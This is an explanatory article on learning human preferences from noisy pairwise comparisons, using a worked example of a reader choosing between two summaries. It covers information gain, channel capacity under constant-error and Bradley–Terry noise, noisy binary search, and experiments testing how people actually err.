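# Learning human preferences from noisy pairwise comparisons: how the noise model and the set of alternatives limit what each question can teach

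## What one comparison can reveal

Preference learning means working out what a person values from the choices they make. Its basic tool is the paired comparison, in which the person picks the one they prefer of two things. A learner, nowadays usually a computer program, estimates the person's preferences from a series of these picks. Psychologists and market researchers have used the method for decades, partly because choosing is easy. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, regard a choice as a more robust measurement than a rating or a full ranking. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of an eye test, where a doctor who keeps asking "better or worse?" finds an accurate prescription among millions within a handful of questions.

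Comparisons have also become a standard way to train language models. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a model of human preferences to those marks. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that such datasets usually keep no record of who answered what, which leaves about one bit of information per person, equivalent to a single yes or no. How much a learner can infer from that answer depends on how people make mistakes and on which pairs the learner can show them.

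The example throughout is a reader choosing between two summaries of the same article. Each summary has two features, detail and brevity, scored from 0 to 10. Summary A scores 8 for detail and 4 for brevity, and summary B scores 4 for detail and 6 for brevity. The summaries are the *alternatives*, and the unknown numbers that determine this reader's taste are the *preference vector*. Real features are rarely this simple. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) describes each summary of a Reddit post by 128 coordinates derived from a language model, which need not correspond to anything a person could name. The example uses two features because they can be drawn on paper and the geometry is the same as in 128 dimensions.

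### From a pair of summaries to a line

The simplest model of a reader's taste is the *linear utility model*, in which the preference vector lists one weight per feature and the value of a summary is the weighted sum of its scores. If d is the reader's weight on detail and b is the weight on brevity, then A has value 8d + 4b and B has value 4d + 6b. A reader who gives both features a weight of 1 values A at 12 and B at 10, and so prefers A. A reader who gives detail a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 3 values A at 20 and B at 22, and so prefers B.

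We can plot every possible reader as a point, with d on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. The two summaries tie when 4d = 2b, which is the line b = 2d. Readers below the line prefer A and readers above it prefer B. The pair of summaries therefore defines a *cut*, a division of the possible preference vectors into those that favour one alternative and those that favour the other. With more than two features, the boundary is a hyperplane, the flat, higher-dimensional equivalent of a line.

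In the linear model, the boundary always passes through the origin, because someone with zero weight on everything is indifferent between any two summaries. Only the difference between the alternatives matters, here 4 points of detail against 2 of brevity. The length of the preference vector does not affect the true preference, because doubling both weights moves the reader along a ray from the origin without crossing the boundary. Ge and colleagues, who use the linear model for language-model responses, therefore fix every preference vector at length one.

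Under the linear model, anyone who gives detail a positive weight must, other things equal, want as much of it as possible. The *ideal point model*, which Nadagouda and colleagues trace to a 1950 article by Clyde Coombs, avoids this implication by giving each feature a best level. *As you like it* (2018) notes that too much of a feature can be as unwelcome as too little. In the ideal point model, the preference vector is a location in the same space as the summaries, and the reader prefers whichever summary is closer to it.

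The boundary is again a straight line, for a slightly less obvious reason. Let w be the reader's ideal point. The reader prefers A when the squared distance from w to B exceeds the squared distance from w to A, and the gap between them is

‖w − B‖² − ‖w − A‖² = 2(A − B)·w − (‖A‖² − ‖B‖²).

The squared length of w appears in both squared distances and cancels, leaving a comparison that is linear in w. The boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment from A to B. For the two summaries above, it is the line 2w₁ − w₂ = 7, where w₁ is the ideal level of detail and w₂ is the ideal brevity. A reader with ideal (7, 5) is on A's side of the line, and one with ideal (5, 5) is on B's.

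This line does not pass through the origin, which affects which questions are worth asking. If we take two points off every score, the summaries become (6, 2) and (2, 4). The difference between them is unchanged, so in the linear model the cut is the same line and the new question repeats the old one. In the ideal point model, the cut moves to the parallel line 2w₁ − w₂ = 5. A reader whose ideal is (6, 6) lies between the two lines and prefers B in the original pair but the more detailed summary in the new one.

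Jamieson and Nowak note that the ideal point model contains the linear one. If the ideal point is very far away in some direction, the fixed term in the formula becomes negligible, and the reader wants as much as possible of whatever lies in that direction. The two models also agree when all the alternatives are the same distance from the origin, because the fixed term is then zero and every cut passes through the origin.

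### Information gain

The learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible preference vectors. After an answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*. It multiplies the prior probability of each vector by the probability that a reader with that vector would have given the observed answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. If readers never err, this probability is 1 on one side of the cut and 0 on the other, so the answer rules out every vector on one side.

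*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty is left. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them, measured in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, and it takes three yes-or-no questions to single one out. Preference vectors vary continuously, so an integral replaces the sum, but halving a region over which the probability is evenly spread still lowers the entropy by one bit.

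The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in entropy about the preference vector once the answer is in. Information theorists know the same quantity as mutual information, and it is symmetric, so there is a second way to compute it:

information gain = H(answer) − H(answer given preferences).

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the reader will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the preference vector exactly, averaged over the vectors that are still possible. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) use this form in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* because it takes much less computation. It measures uncertainty about the answer, which has two outcomes, rather than about the preference vector, which may have many dimensions.

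Both terms are needed. If a reader tosses a coin to choose between every pair, the answer is completely unpredictable, so the first term is 1 bit. But the second term is also 1 bit, so the answer provides no information about the reader's preferences. The slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the aim as asking a question that the model is uncertain about but the person can answer clearly.

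The one-bit limit follows at once. If the learner thinks the reader will choose A with probability p, the first term is

H(answer) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which peaks at p = ½, where it equals 1. The second term cannot be negative. So no question with two possible answers has an information gain above one bit, whatever the noise, the number of features or the cleverness of the learner.

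Most questions yield less than one bit even when the reader never makes a mistake. In the linear model, a learner might know only that the reader likes both detail and brevity, with every direction from "detail alone" to "brevity alone" equally likely. These directions fill a 90-degree arc. The cut between A and B crosses it at about 63 degrees, so the learner expects A with probability 0.70, and a noiseless answer is worth 0.88 bits. Summaries scored (7, 4) and (5, 6) trade two points of detail for two of brevity, so their cut falls at 45 degrees. This is a *balanced cut*, with half of the probability on each side, and a noiseless answer is worth the full bit.

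At the other extreme, one summary might offer 6.4 more points of detail than the other but 0.1 points less brevity. About 99 readers in 100 would choose it. A noiseless answer to this question provides 0.08 bits on average, roughly a twelfth of what the balanced cut provides. The expected answer, which arrives 99% of the time, removes about 0.015 bits of uncertainty, while the surprising one removes 6.6 bits. A single answer can therefore provide far more than one bit, but such answers are too rare to raise the average above the one-bit limit.

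The limit also sets a minimum on the number of questions. Ten summaries have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and identifying one takes at least 22 noiseless comparisons if every ordering is possible. In the ideal point model with two features, most orderings are impossible. The 45 bisecting lines between ten summaries divide the plane into only 916 cells, a count given by a recursion that Jamieson and Nowak use. Each cell corresponds to one ordering, so the minimum drops to ten comparisons. For n alternatives with d features, the minimum grows like 2d log₂ n when n is large.

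Learning the preference vector itself takes about one bit per feature for each halving of the error. Canal and colleagues prove a version of this for the ideal point model with a uniform prior over a cube. They show that no choice of questions or estimation method can guarantee a mean squared error that falls faster than by a factor of four for every d questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on allocating donor hearts, gives a bound of the same form for linear weights. The number of questions must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), where ε is the error the learner will tolerate.

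### Three assumptions that share a name

People make errors, which raise the second term of the information gain. To measure the increase, we need to distinguish the *true answer*, the choice that the preference vector implies, from the answer the learner observes. *Response noise* is whatever makes the two differ. Papers in this field often describe this noise as independent, but they do not all mean the same thing by "independent".

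"Noisy" may mean that errors don't depend on how strong the preference is. If one reader finds A far better than B and another finds it barely better, both are equally likely to answer B by mistake. Pallone and colleagues assume this *preference-independent noise*. Formally, given the true answer, the observed answer is independent of the preference vector. The error rate may still depend on which answer is true. For example, a reader who tends to press the left-hand button will err more often when the better summary is on the right. This is compatible with the assumption as long as the tendency doesn't depend on the strength of the preference.

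Canal and colleagues assume that errors on different questions are unrelated, given the reader's preferences, which lets a learner multiply the probabilities of successive answers. Jamieson and Nowak consider what happens when this assumption fails. If a question goes to a crowd, each new person adds a separate vote, and the majority becomes more reliable as the votes add up. A single person who is asked the same question again may well repeat the same mistake. Jamieson and Nowak call such errors persistent, because repeating the question does not remove them.

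Finally, it may mean that the error rate is the same for every question. This assumption, called *constant error*, is the simplest kind of preference-independent noise for two alternatives. A tired reader violates it but neither of the other assumptions. The error rate might rise from 5% early in a session to 20% by the fortieth question, regardless of how much the reader cares about any particular pair.

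The dispute that most affects the value of a comparison is whether the error rate depends on how strongly a person prefers one option to the other. Intuition suggests that it does. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* notes that human responses may be noisy, especially when two options have nearly equal utility. It assumes that answers agree with the true values up to a margin δ, so only pairs closer than the margin can be answered wrongly. Pallone and colleagues assume a constant error rate, but their justification fits that assumption a little awkwardly. They describe a person who picks at random in a moment of indecision, particularly when none of the options inspires a strong opinion, and such moments seem more likely when the options are close in value. Their assumption is mathematically attractive because it gives each question a fixed maximum information gain, the *channel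 capacity*, which does not depend on what the learner already believes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The main rival to constant error is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which errors become more common as the two alternatives get closer in value. The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in value between them, or equivalently

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B)).

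*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Its uses since then have ranged from wine tasting to the development of large language models. The related Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, and in practice the two models usually give very similar fits. For the ideal point model, Canal and colleagues replace the difference in value with the difference in squared distance, multiplied by a constant that sets how reliable the reader is.

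The Bradley–Terry model keeps the assumption that errors on different questions are independent given the preferences, but drops the other two. The reader who weights detail and brevity at 1 each values A two points above B and wrongly chooses B 12% of the time. A reader with weights of 1 and 1.9 also prefers A, but by only 0.2 points, and chooses B 45% of the time. Under constant error, both readers would make mistakes equally often. Only experiments on people can settle which model is more accurate.

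The length of the preference vector now affects the observed answers, though it had no effect on the true ones. Doubling the first reader's weights to 2 each doubles the gap in value to 4 and cuts the error rate from 12% to about 2%. A learner who accepts the Bradley–Terry model can therefore use the pattern of mistakes to estimate how strongly a reader feels, which would be impossible if the error rate were constant.

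## When errors do not depend on the preferences

Suppose the reader picks the wrong summary 15% of the time on every pair, however strong the preference. With constant error, the only property of a pair that affects the information gain is how much of the learner's probability lies on each side of the cut. Pallone and colleagues prove this for all preference-independent noise. They also show that always asking the most informative question next works as well as planning ahead, as long as the alternatives allow the right cut each time.

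### The noise assumptions

Pallone and colleagues use the linear utility model with a continuous prior and place three conditions on the answers. One is that the preference vector determines the true answer, with a fixed rule to break exact ties. Whether this holds depends partly on which features the learner records. If summaries also differ in tone but the learner records only detail and brevity, two readers who weight those features identically can disagree without either making a mistake.

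They also require that, given the true answer, the observed answer depends on neither the preference vector nor earlier answers. The error probabilities also stay the same from one question to the next, which excludes a reader who makes more errors when tired.

The remaining condition is that readers who prefer A and readers who prefer B must give answers with different probabilities. With two alternatives and a constant error rate, this excludes only an error rate of exactly 50%. A learner who knows that the error rate is 85% can reverse every answer and treat the error rate as 15%. An answer can be any signal whose probabilities the learner knows, including "I can't decide".

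### Reweighting the two sides of the cut

Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every preference vector on A's side by one number and the probability of every vector on B's side by another. Take summaries A and B from the running example, and a learner who knows only that the reader likes both features. The cut puts 70.5% of the probability on A's side. With a 15% error rate, the learner expects to hear "A" with probability

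0.705 × 0.85 + 0.295 × 0.15 = 0.643.

If the reader says "A", the learner multiplies the probability on A's side by 0.85/0.643, or 1.32, and the probability on B's side by 0.15/0.643, or 0.23. This raises A's side from 70.5% to 93%. If the reader says "B", B's side rises from 29.5% to 70%.

Within each side, the relative probabilities don't change. The vectors for a reader who cares only about detail and for one who barely prefers A get the same multiplier, so the answer provides no evidence about how strong the preference is. After many questions, the posterior depends only on the prior and on how many answers each vector disagrees with. Each disagreement divides a vector's weight, relative to a vector that agrees, by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A vector that disagrees with one answer in twenty therefore remains a serious candidate, whereas a learner that assumed no noise would have discarded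 it.

### Two identities

Writing H(X | Y) for the average uncertainty about X once Y is known, and I(X; Y) for the information that each provides about the other, we have

I(preferences; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | preferences)
= H(answer) − H(answer | preferences, true answer)
= H(answer) − H(answer | true answer)
= I(true answer; answer).

The first line is the definition of information gain. Also conditioning on the true answer changes nothing, because the preference vector already determines it. We can then drop the preferences, because they don't affect the errors once the true answer is known. The last line applies the same definition to the true answer. The condition that different true answers produce different mixtures ensures that some question has a gain above zero, but the derivation doesn't use it.

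If the chance of a mistake does not depend on the preferences once the true answer is fixed, an answer provides exactly as much information about the whole preference vector as about the true answer to the question just asked. The Bradley–Terry model does not meet this condition, because its chance of a mistake depends on how far apart the values of the two alternatives are.

Pallone and colleagues prove a companion identity, which they call the noise separation equality:

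H(preferences | answer) = H(preferences | true answer) + H(true answer | answer).

Its proof uses the same two assumptions. Because the preferences determine the true answer, uncertainty about the preferences equals joint uncertainty about the preferences and the true answer. This joint uncertainty is the sum of the uncertainty about the true answer and the uncertainty about the preferences that would remain if the true answer were known. The observed answer does not change the second term. A noisy answer therefore leaves the learner with the uncertainty that a perfectly reliable reader would have left, plus the uncertainty about whether this reader answered correctly. At a balanced cut with 15% errors, a reliable answer would remove one bit of uncertainty. The uncertainty about whether the answer is correct is 0.61 bits, so the learner gains 0.39 bits.

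### Gain and capacity at a 15% error rate

Let u be the probability on A's side of the cut, and let ε be the error rate. With h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event that has probability p, the gain is

gain(u) = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)u) − h(ε).

The expression inside the first h is the chance that the reader says "A". The second term is the entropy of the errors, which is the same whichever answer is true. For general preference-independent noise, h(ε) becomes the average of the entropies under the two true answers, weighted by u and 1 − u. The formula depends on the pair only through u.

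Comparing summaries scored (7, 4) and (5, 6) divides the possible preferences in the same way as comparing summaries scored (5.1, 5.0) and (5.0, 5.1). Under constant error, the two questions are therefore equally informative, even though almost nobody could tell the second pair apart. A learner that assumed constant error would have no reason to avoid near ties.

Under constant error, the gain is largest at u = ½. The channel capacity is therefore 1 − h(ε), which is 0.39 bits for a 15% error rate. Unbalanced cuts yield less:

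| Probability on each side | Gain without errors (bits) | Gain with 15% errors (bits) | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 36% |
| 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.081 | 28% |
| 99/1 | 0.081 | 0.017 | 21% |

The last column shows that noise reduces the gain from unbalanced cuts by a larger fraction than the gain from balanced ones. Without noise, most of the value of a 99/1 question comes from the rare surprising answer. With 15% errors, the reader gives the surprising answer about 16% of the time, and 95% of those answers are mistakes. A surprising answer therefore raises the probability of the unlikely side only from 1% to about 5%. The balanced question has more than 22 times the gain of the 99/1 question, compared with about 12 times if readers never err.

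Errors on 15% of the questions remove 61% of the information. A reader who errs 15% of the time behaves like one who answers truthfully 70% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, since half of the coin tosses are right. Pallone and colleagues point out that a learner told which answers were random could discard them and keep 0.70 bits per question. The learner loses about 0.31 bits more because it doesn't know which answers to discard.

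Abstentions reduce capacity much less than errors do. If the reader says "I can't decide" 15% of the time and never errs otherwise, the capacity is 0.85 bits. *Twenty Questions with Noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) lists the formula for this case alongside the one for constant error. The formula assumes that indecision is no more common for near ties than for easy choices, so it is only a rough guide to the value of a "can't decide" button.

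Capacity also falls faster than reliability as the error rate rises. It is 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate, 0.12 bits at 30%, and 0.03 bits at 40%. When the error rate is near 50%, halving its distance from 50% divides the capacity by about four.

### Why planning ahead gains nothing

A *greedy* learner asks whichever question has the largest expected gain now. Pallone and colleagues call the greedy rule for information gain *entropy pursuit* and prove that it is optimal over any number of questions when the learner can always make the best cut. In many other sequential problems, being greedy is a mistake because the best immediate step can leave poor options for later.

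The expected information from K questions is the sum of the expected gains from each, calculated from the posterior when that question is asked. Each expected gain is at most the capacity C, so no strategy can gain more than K × C bits on average. A learner who makes the best possible cut every time gains an expected C bits per question and reaches this limit. With a 15% error rate, twenty questions can therefore remove at most 7.8 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 20 bits if the reader never erred.

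Since the capacity C doesn't depend on the learner's beliefs, an unlucky run of answers can't make the next question less valuable. Jedynak and colleagues had earlier reached the same conclusion by working backwards from the last question. With one question left, the best expected result is the current entropy minus C. With two left, the learner should minimise the expected entropy after the next answer minus C, and because C is constant, it can be ignored in choosing the question. The same step works for three questions and so on. If the available alternatives can't provide the required cut after some answers, the expected reduction from later questions is no longer constant and the argument fails.

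In the summary example, the pair scored (7, 4) and (5, 6) divides the 90-degree arc of possible directions at 45 degrees. If the reader picks the more detailed summary, the half of the arc nearer to "detail alone" has 85% of the probability, and the next cut should fall at the new median, about 26.5 degrees. If answers were noiseless, the next cut would fall at 22.5 degrees, the middle of the remaining half, but here the other half still has 15% of the probability. Summaries scored (6, 4) and (5, 6), which trade one point of detail for two of brevity, cut the arc at 26.6 degrees and yield almost the full 0.39 bits. Repeating the original question would yield only 0.21 bits, even if the reader's errors were independent each time.

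### The cost of an imperfect cut

A real collection of summaries will rarely contain a pair that makes exactly the best cut. Pallone and colleagues show that the loss grows with the square of the distance from that cut, so small imperfections cost little. For constant error with two alternatives, their bounds are

(a² log₂ e / 2c) × D² ≤ C − gain ≤ (a² log₂ e / 2w) × D².

Here a is the share of answers that aren't random (0.7 in the example), c is the chance of a correct answer (0.85), and w is the chance of a wrong one (0.15). D is the Euclidean distance between the actual pair of probabilities and the ideal pair. For an 80/20 cut, D² = 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the loss must lie between 0.075 and 0.424 bits. The actual loss, 0.390 − 0.259 = 0.131 bits, is within these bounds.

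The upper bound is useless in this case, since it exceeds the whole capacity. An approximation around the balanced cut gives a much better estimate,

loss ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)² log₂ e × (u − ½)²,

which comes to 0.127 bits for the 80/20 cut. A 60/40 cut costs 0.014 bits, less than 4% of the capacity, and a 55/45 cut costs less than 1%. A learner who searches a large collection for the perfect question is therefore wasting effort once it has found a pair that splits the probability 55/45.

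### When the best cut is not half and half

Suppose that the reader always picks the left-hand summary when it is better, but also picks it 30% of the time when the right-hand one is better. A choice of the right-hand summary is then conclusive, and a choice of the left-hand one is not. Jedynak and colleagues include noise of this form, known to engineers as a Z channel, among their examples. If the error rate on the unreliable side is ε, the best probability for that side is

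u* = 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 + e^(h(ε)/(1 − ε)))],

where h(ε) now uses natural logarithms. At ε = 0.3, this gives 42%. The learner does slightly better by placing the summary it expects the reader to prefer on the left, where the reader's answers are more reliable.

The best cut yields 0.504 bits, only slightly more than the 0.493 bits from a balanced one. Even as ε approaches 1, the best share for the unreliable side falls only to about 37%, and a balanced cut still achieves about 94% of the capacity. Whether errors occur in one direction or both matters more than adjusting the cut. A balanced question has a 15% average error rate here too, but it yields 0.49 bits rather than the 0.39 bits of symmetric errors, because one of the two answers is never wrong.

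### Adding a third alternative

The same formulas cover questions with more than two alternatives. The preference vectors then fall into three or more regions, one for each possible true answer. If the reader picks the best of three summaries 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the best question gives each summary a probability of one third. Its gain is

log₂ 3 − H(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) = 1.585 − 0.922 = 0.66 bits.

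For the same reader, who answers truthfully 70% of the time and randomly 30% of the time, adding a third summary raises the gain from 0.39 to 0.66 bits. Pallone and colleagues warn against using entropy to decide how many alternatives to offer. By this measure, adding alternatives would always help, but they expect answers to become less reliable as the number grows, until the person faces "decision paralysis" and the answers contain no useful information. In the example, the third summary stops helping if it lowers the share of correct answers from 80% to about 69%.

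Some kinds of noise make a third alternative worthless even if the learner models the noise correctly. Suppose the third summary appears at the bottom of the screen and readers never notice it. Readers who would like it best choose between the other two at random, while everyone else errs 15% of the time as before. If the learner considers each summary equally likely to be the reader's favorite, the answer provides 0.26 bits, compared with 0.39 bits from a plain comparison of two. The best question is one where the learner is certain that the third summary is not the favorite, and it provides the same 0.39 bits as the plain comparison.

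Pallone and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the answers of people who prefer one alternative look like a mixture of the answers of people who prefer the others, the optimal question never makes that alternative a possible true answer. A random choice between the first two summaries is such a mixture, because it averages the answers of readers who prefer each of them. With only two alternatives this can't happen, and the best cut always gives some probability to both sides.

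### Noisy binary search

The rule of halving the probability comes from binary search, in which someone looks for a number by repeatedly asking whether it is above or below some point. Robert Nowak, in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), attributes the version in which some answers are wrong to Alfréd Rényi and describes its link to telecommunications. Horstein (1963), in *Sequential transmission using noiseless feedback*, considered a sender who transmits a number over a line that flips some of the bits, while a perfect return line shows the sender what arrived. According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), Horstein's sender always transmits whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's posterior.

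Preference learning with one feature is the same problem. Suppose a reader's ideal summary length is between 0 and 1,000 words. In the ideal point model, a choice between 300 and 500 words shows whether the ideal is above or below 400, and the reader's mistakes act like the flipped bits. The learner chooses the questions itself, so it needs no return line.

Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974), in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, studied the search problem under the assumption that the probability of each measurement result depends only on which side of the measured point the unknown number lies. This is preference-independent noise in one dimension. Their procedure divides the range into small intervals and gives each the same starting probability. After every answer, it reweights the two sides and asks the next question close to the new median. In the version in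 *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019), the update deliberately treats the answers as slightly less reliable than they are. *Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise* (2016) describes the scheme as a discrete form of Horstein's. According to *Causal Posterior Matching and its Applications* (2020), Shayevitz and Feder later proved rigorously that Horstein's own method reaches capacity.

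Capacity alone doesn't determine how many questions a search takes. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound for finding an item's place in an ordered list of n items with probability of failure δ. For large n, the expected number of comparisons is at least about

(1 − δ) log₂ n / C + 2 log(1/δ) / [(1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)].

The first term is the information needed to locate the item, divided by the capacity. The second is the number of comparisons with the item's two immediate neighbours needed to be confident of the result. For 1,000 positions, a 15% error rate and a 1% chance of failure, the terms come to about 25 and 8 comparisons, whereas a noiseless search needs 10 in total.

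Jedynak and colleagues extended the theory from points on a line to questions about arbitrary sets in any number of dimensions, allowing any noise that depends only on the true answer. Pallone and colleagues applied it to choices, where the learner can use only the cuts that some set of alternatives produces.

### Low entropy is not the same as accuracy

These optimality results are all about entropy, which does not measure how far a wrong estimate is from the truth. In an example from Jedynak and colleagues, the learner can ask about any set, so it can ask for the unknown number's binary digits one at a time. Every question is then balanced, so this method lowers entropy as quickly as bisection does, and the learner can write out all the questions in advance. But because it asks for each digit only once, a 15% error rate leaves a 15% chance that the first digit is wrong and the estimate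 is in the wrong half of the range, however many later digits the learner collects.

Bisection does better because it can correct early mistakes. If the early answers were wrong, later answers mostly point towards the same end of the favoured region and move the median out of it. The 2026 paper *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* proves that the method converges geometrically, meaning that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each question. According to the abstract, the convergence rate was previously unclear, although the method had worked well in practice.

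With several features, a learner can also reach low entropy while knowing nothing about one of them. Suppose the learner knows a reader's ideal level of detail to within 0.01 points but knows nothing about the ideal brevity on its 10-point scale. The remaining region has an area of 0.1. A learner who knows both ideals to within about 0.3 points has a region of the same area, and so the same entropy, but would usually recommend better summaries. Jedynak and colleagues therefore also study a goal that depends on whichever of two features the learner knows less well. They show that when each question concerns one feature, and the two are independent under the prior, the learner should ask more often about the feature with the noisier answers. With error rates of 15% for detail and 30% for brevity, about 77% of the questions should be about brevity.

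The assumption of a fixed error rate also caused trouble in binary search. Engineers use bisection to find where a function crosses zero when they can measure it only with noise. Near the crossing the function is close to zero, so errors in reading its sign become more common, as they might for a near tie between two summaries. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) calls the fixed-probability assumption "problematic in applications". Frazier and Henderson also co-wrote the preference-learning paper that relies on preference-independent noise. The 2016 paper's remedy for root-finding is to repeat the measurement at each point until the results favour one direction strongly enough. That works for a simulation that produces fresh noise on every run, but it is much less promising for a person, whose errors may persist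 when a question is repeated.

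## Whether people err as the models assume

The capacity of 0.39 bits per question depends on the assumption of constant error, under which a reader is as likely to err when two summaries are nearly equal as when one is far better. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption by asking people the same question more than once. Their results mostly suggest that constant error does not fully describe how people choose, although some mistakes do seem unrelated to preferences.

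### The case for preference-independent noise

A reader may tap the wrong button, forget which summary was on the left, or click through the last ten questions without reading them. Someone who clicks at random picks the worse summary half the time, whether it is slightly worse or terrible. A habit of pressing the left button doesn't depend on how strong the preference is either.

Constant error also has only one parameter, and the learner needs to know only which summary a given preference vector favours, not by how much. If we replace the value of every summary with its square root, the order of the summaries stays the same, and so do the predictions under constant error. But the Bradley–Terry predictions change a great deal. Values of 12 and 10 differ by 2, which implies mistakes 12% of the time, but their square roots differ by only 0.3, which implies mistakes 43% of the time. A learner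 who isn't sure how to scale values may therefore reasonably prefer constant error.

A constant-error model also limits the damage from one bad answer. With a 15% error rate, no answer can change the relative odds of two preference vectors by a factor of more than about 5.7. Under a Bradley–Terry model, if a reader values one summary 8 points above the other but chooses the other, the odds of the reader's true preference vector, relative to one with the opposite gap, fall by a factor of nearly 3,000. That update is a serious error if the reader merely pressed the wrong button.

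### Judgments that fluctuate

The evidence against constant error begins with Louis Leon Thurstone, an American psychologist who in 1927 proposed measuring sensations through comparisons. In the method, as Moscati describes it in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a person sees pairs of lights and picks the one in each pair that seems brighter. The same person sometimes gives different answers to the same pair because of errors of judgment, distraction or changes in sensitivity, so Thurstone ranked the lights by how often the person picked each one.

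Distraction could cause a mistake on any pair of lights, but changes in sensitivity matter mainly when the lights are similar in brightness. Moment-to-moment variation in how bright the lights appear can easily reverse a small difference but rarely a large one. Suppose the difference in apparent brightness is normally distributed. The person then picks the dimmer light 46% of the time when the mean difference is a tenth of the standard deviation, and 2% of the time when it is twice the standard deviation.

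Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, applied Thurstone's approach to choices about money in a 1949 experiment at Harvard, published in 1951. Their subjects, ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, played for real money and faced the same gambles repeatedly. For each gamble, the experimenters showed a hand of poker dice, told the subject the odds of beating it and named a prize. The subject could refuse, or roll five dice and either win the prize or lose five cents. The chance of winning ranged from 67% down to 1%, and the prizes from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

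This design measures closeness without relying on the subject's choices, since a larger prize at the same odds is always better. For a hand that subjects had a 33% chance of beating, someone who cares only about average winnings breaks even at a prize of about ten cents. With a constant error rate of 15%, this person would accept 15% of the time at any prize below ten cents and 85% of the time above it. If errors depend on value, the acceptance rate instead climbs gradually from near zero to near 100% as the prize grows, passing 50% at ten cents.

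Mosteller and Nogee defined indifference as accepting a gamble half the time. According to Moscati, they criticised the standard economic theory for assuming more consistency than their subjects showed, and argued that preferences normally come in degrees. They estimated the value of money for every subject except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. When they used the estimates to predict choices between more complicated gambles, the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", but generally in the right direction.

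The experiment supports a gradual change in acceptance, but it can't show what caused the variation. Some of the odds were awkward, such as 20.24 to 1. A subject who misjudged them differently each time would waver near the break-even prize even if their taste for money never changed. Misjudged odds and changing tastes have similar consequences for a learner. A reader choosing between summaries must likewise judge how detailed each one is, and errors in that judgment matter most when the summaries are nearly tied.

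In 1955, Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, two philosophers at Stanford, asked seven music students to choose between gambles with classical records as prizes. Many of the choices were intransitive, as when a student picks the first option over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Moscati thinks this was probably because most students found the records too similar.

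If the error rate is the same for every pair, the similarity of the options shouldn't affect how often choices form a cycle. A person who has a true order for three options and makes independent mistakes at rate ε produces a cycle with probability ε(1 − ε), or 13% at a 15% error rate. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair produces a cycle 25% of the time. More cycles among similar records would therefore favour value-dependent noise, but seven students are too few to settle the matter, and they chose between gambles, not records.

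### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions allow a more direct test. If errors are independent and occur at rate ε, a person's two answers differ with probability

2ε(1 − ε),

which is the chance that exactly one of them is wrong. At a 15% error rate, this is about 26% on every pair. People may disagree about which alternative is better, and some may be more careless than others, but the average switching rate should still be the same for every pair that the same group answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the switching rate is 50% at an exact tie, 21% when the alternatives differ by 2 points and 4% when they differ by 4.

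Economists have run many experiments that repeat choices between gambles. People commonly switch their answer in 15–30% of repeated choices, and switching is substantial even when only minutes separate the two questions and nothing relevant has changed. If the constant-error model were correct, these rates would imply error rates of about 8–18%.

Economists cared about the source of these errors because they were using choices to compare theories of how people weigh risks. In 1994, David Harless and Colin Camerer used a model with a constant error rate, while John Hey and Chris Orme added a random error to the value of a gamble, which makes mistakes more likely on close choices. Economists call the second approach a *Fechner model*, after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. Both pairs needed a noise model to compare the theories, so fitting one didn't by itself show that people err that way.

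Wilcox and Ballinger (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested the noise assumptions with questions designed to study the *common ratio effect*. An example is a choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45. Dividing both chances of winning by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers the same option in both questions, but the difference in value is only a quarter as large in the second. Constant error therefore predicts the same error rate on both questions, while the Bradley–Terry model predicts a rise from 12% to 38% if the original difference is 2.

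However, many people take the certain $30 in the first pair and the chance of $45 in the second. This pattern, called the common ratio effect, suggests that the true answer may change between the pairs, as well as the error rate. Wilcox and Ballinger therefore tested six restrictions on choice probabilities for a general class of theories, not just expected utility. They rejected constant error and the assumptions about differences between people that make pooled data a powerful test. The second result makes it risky to infer one person's error rate from many people's answers.

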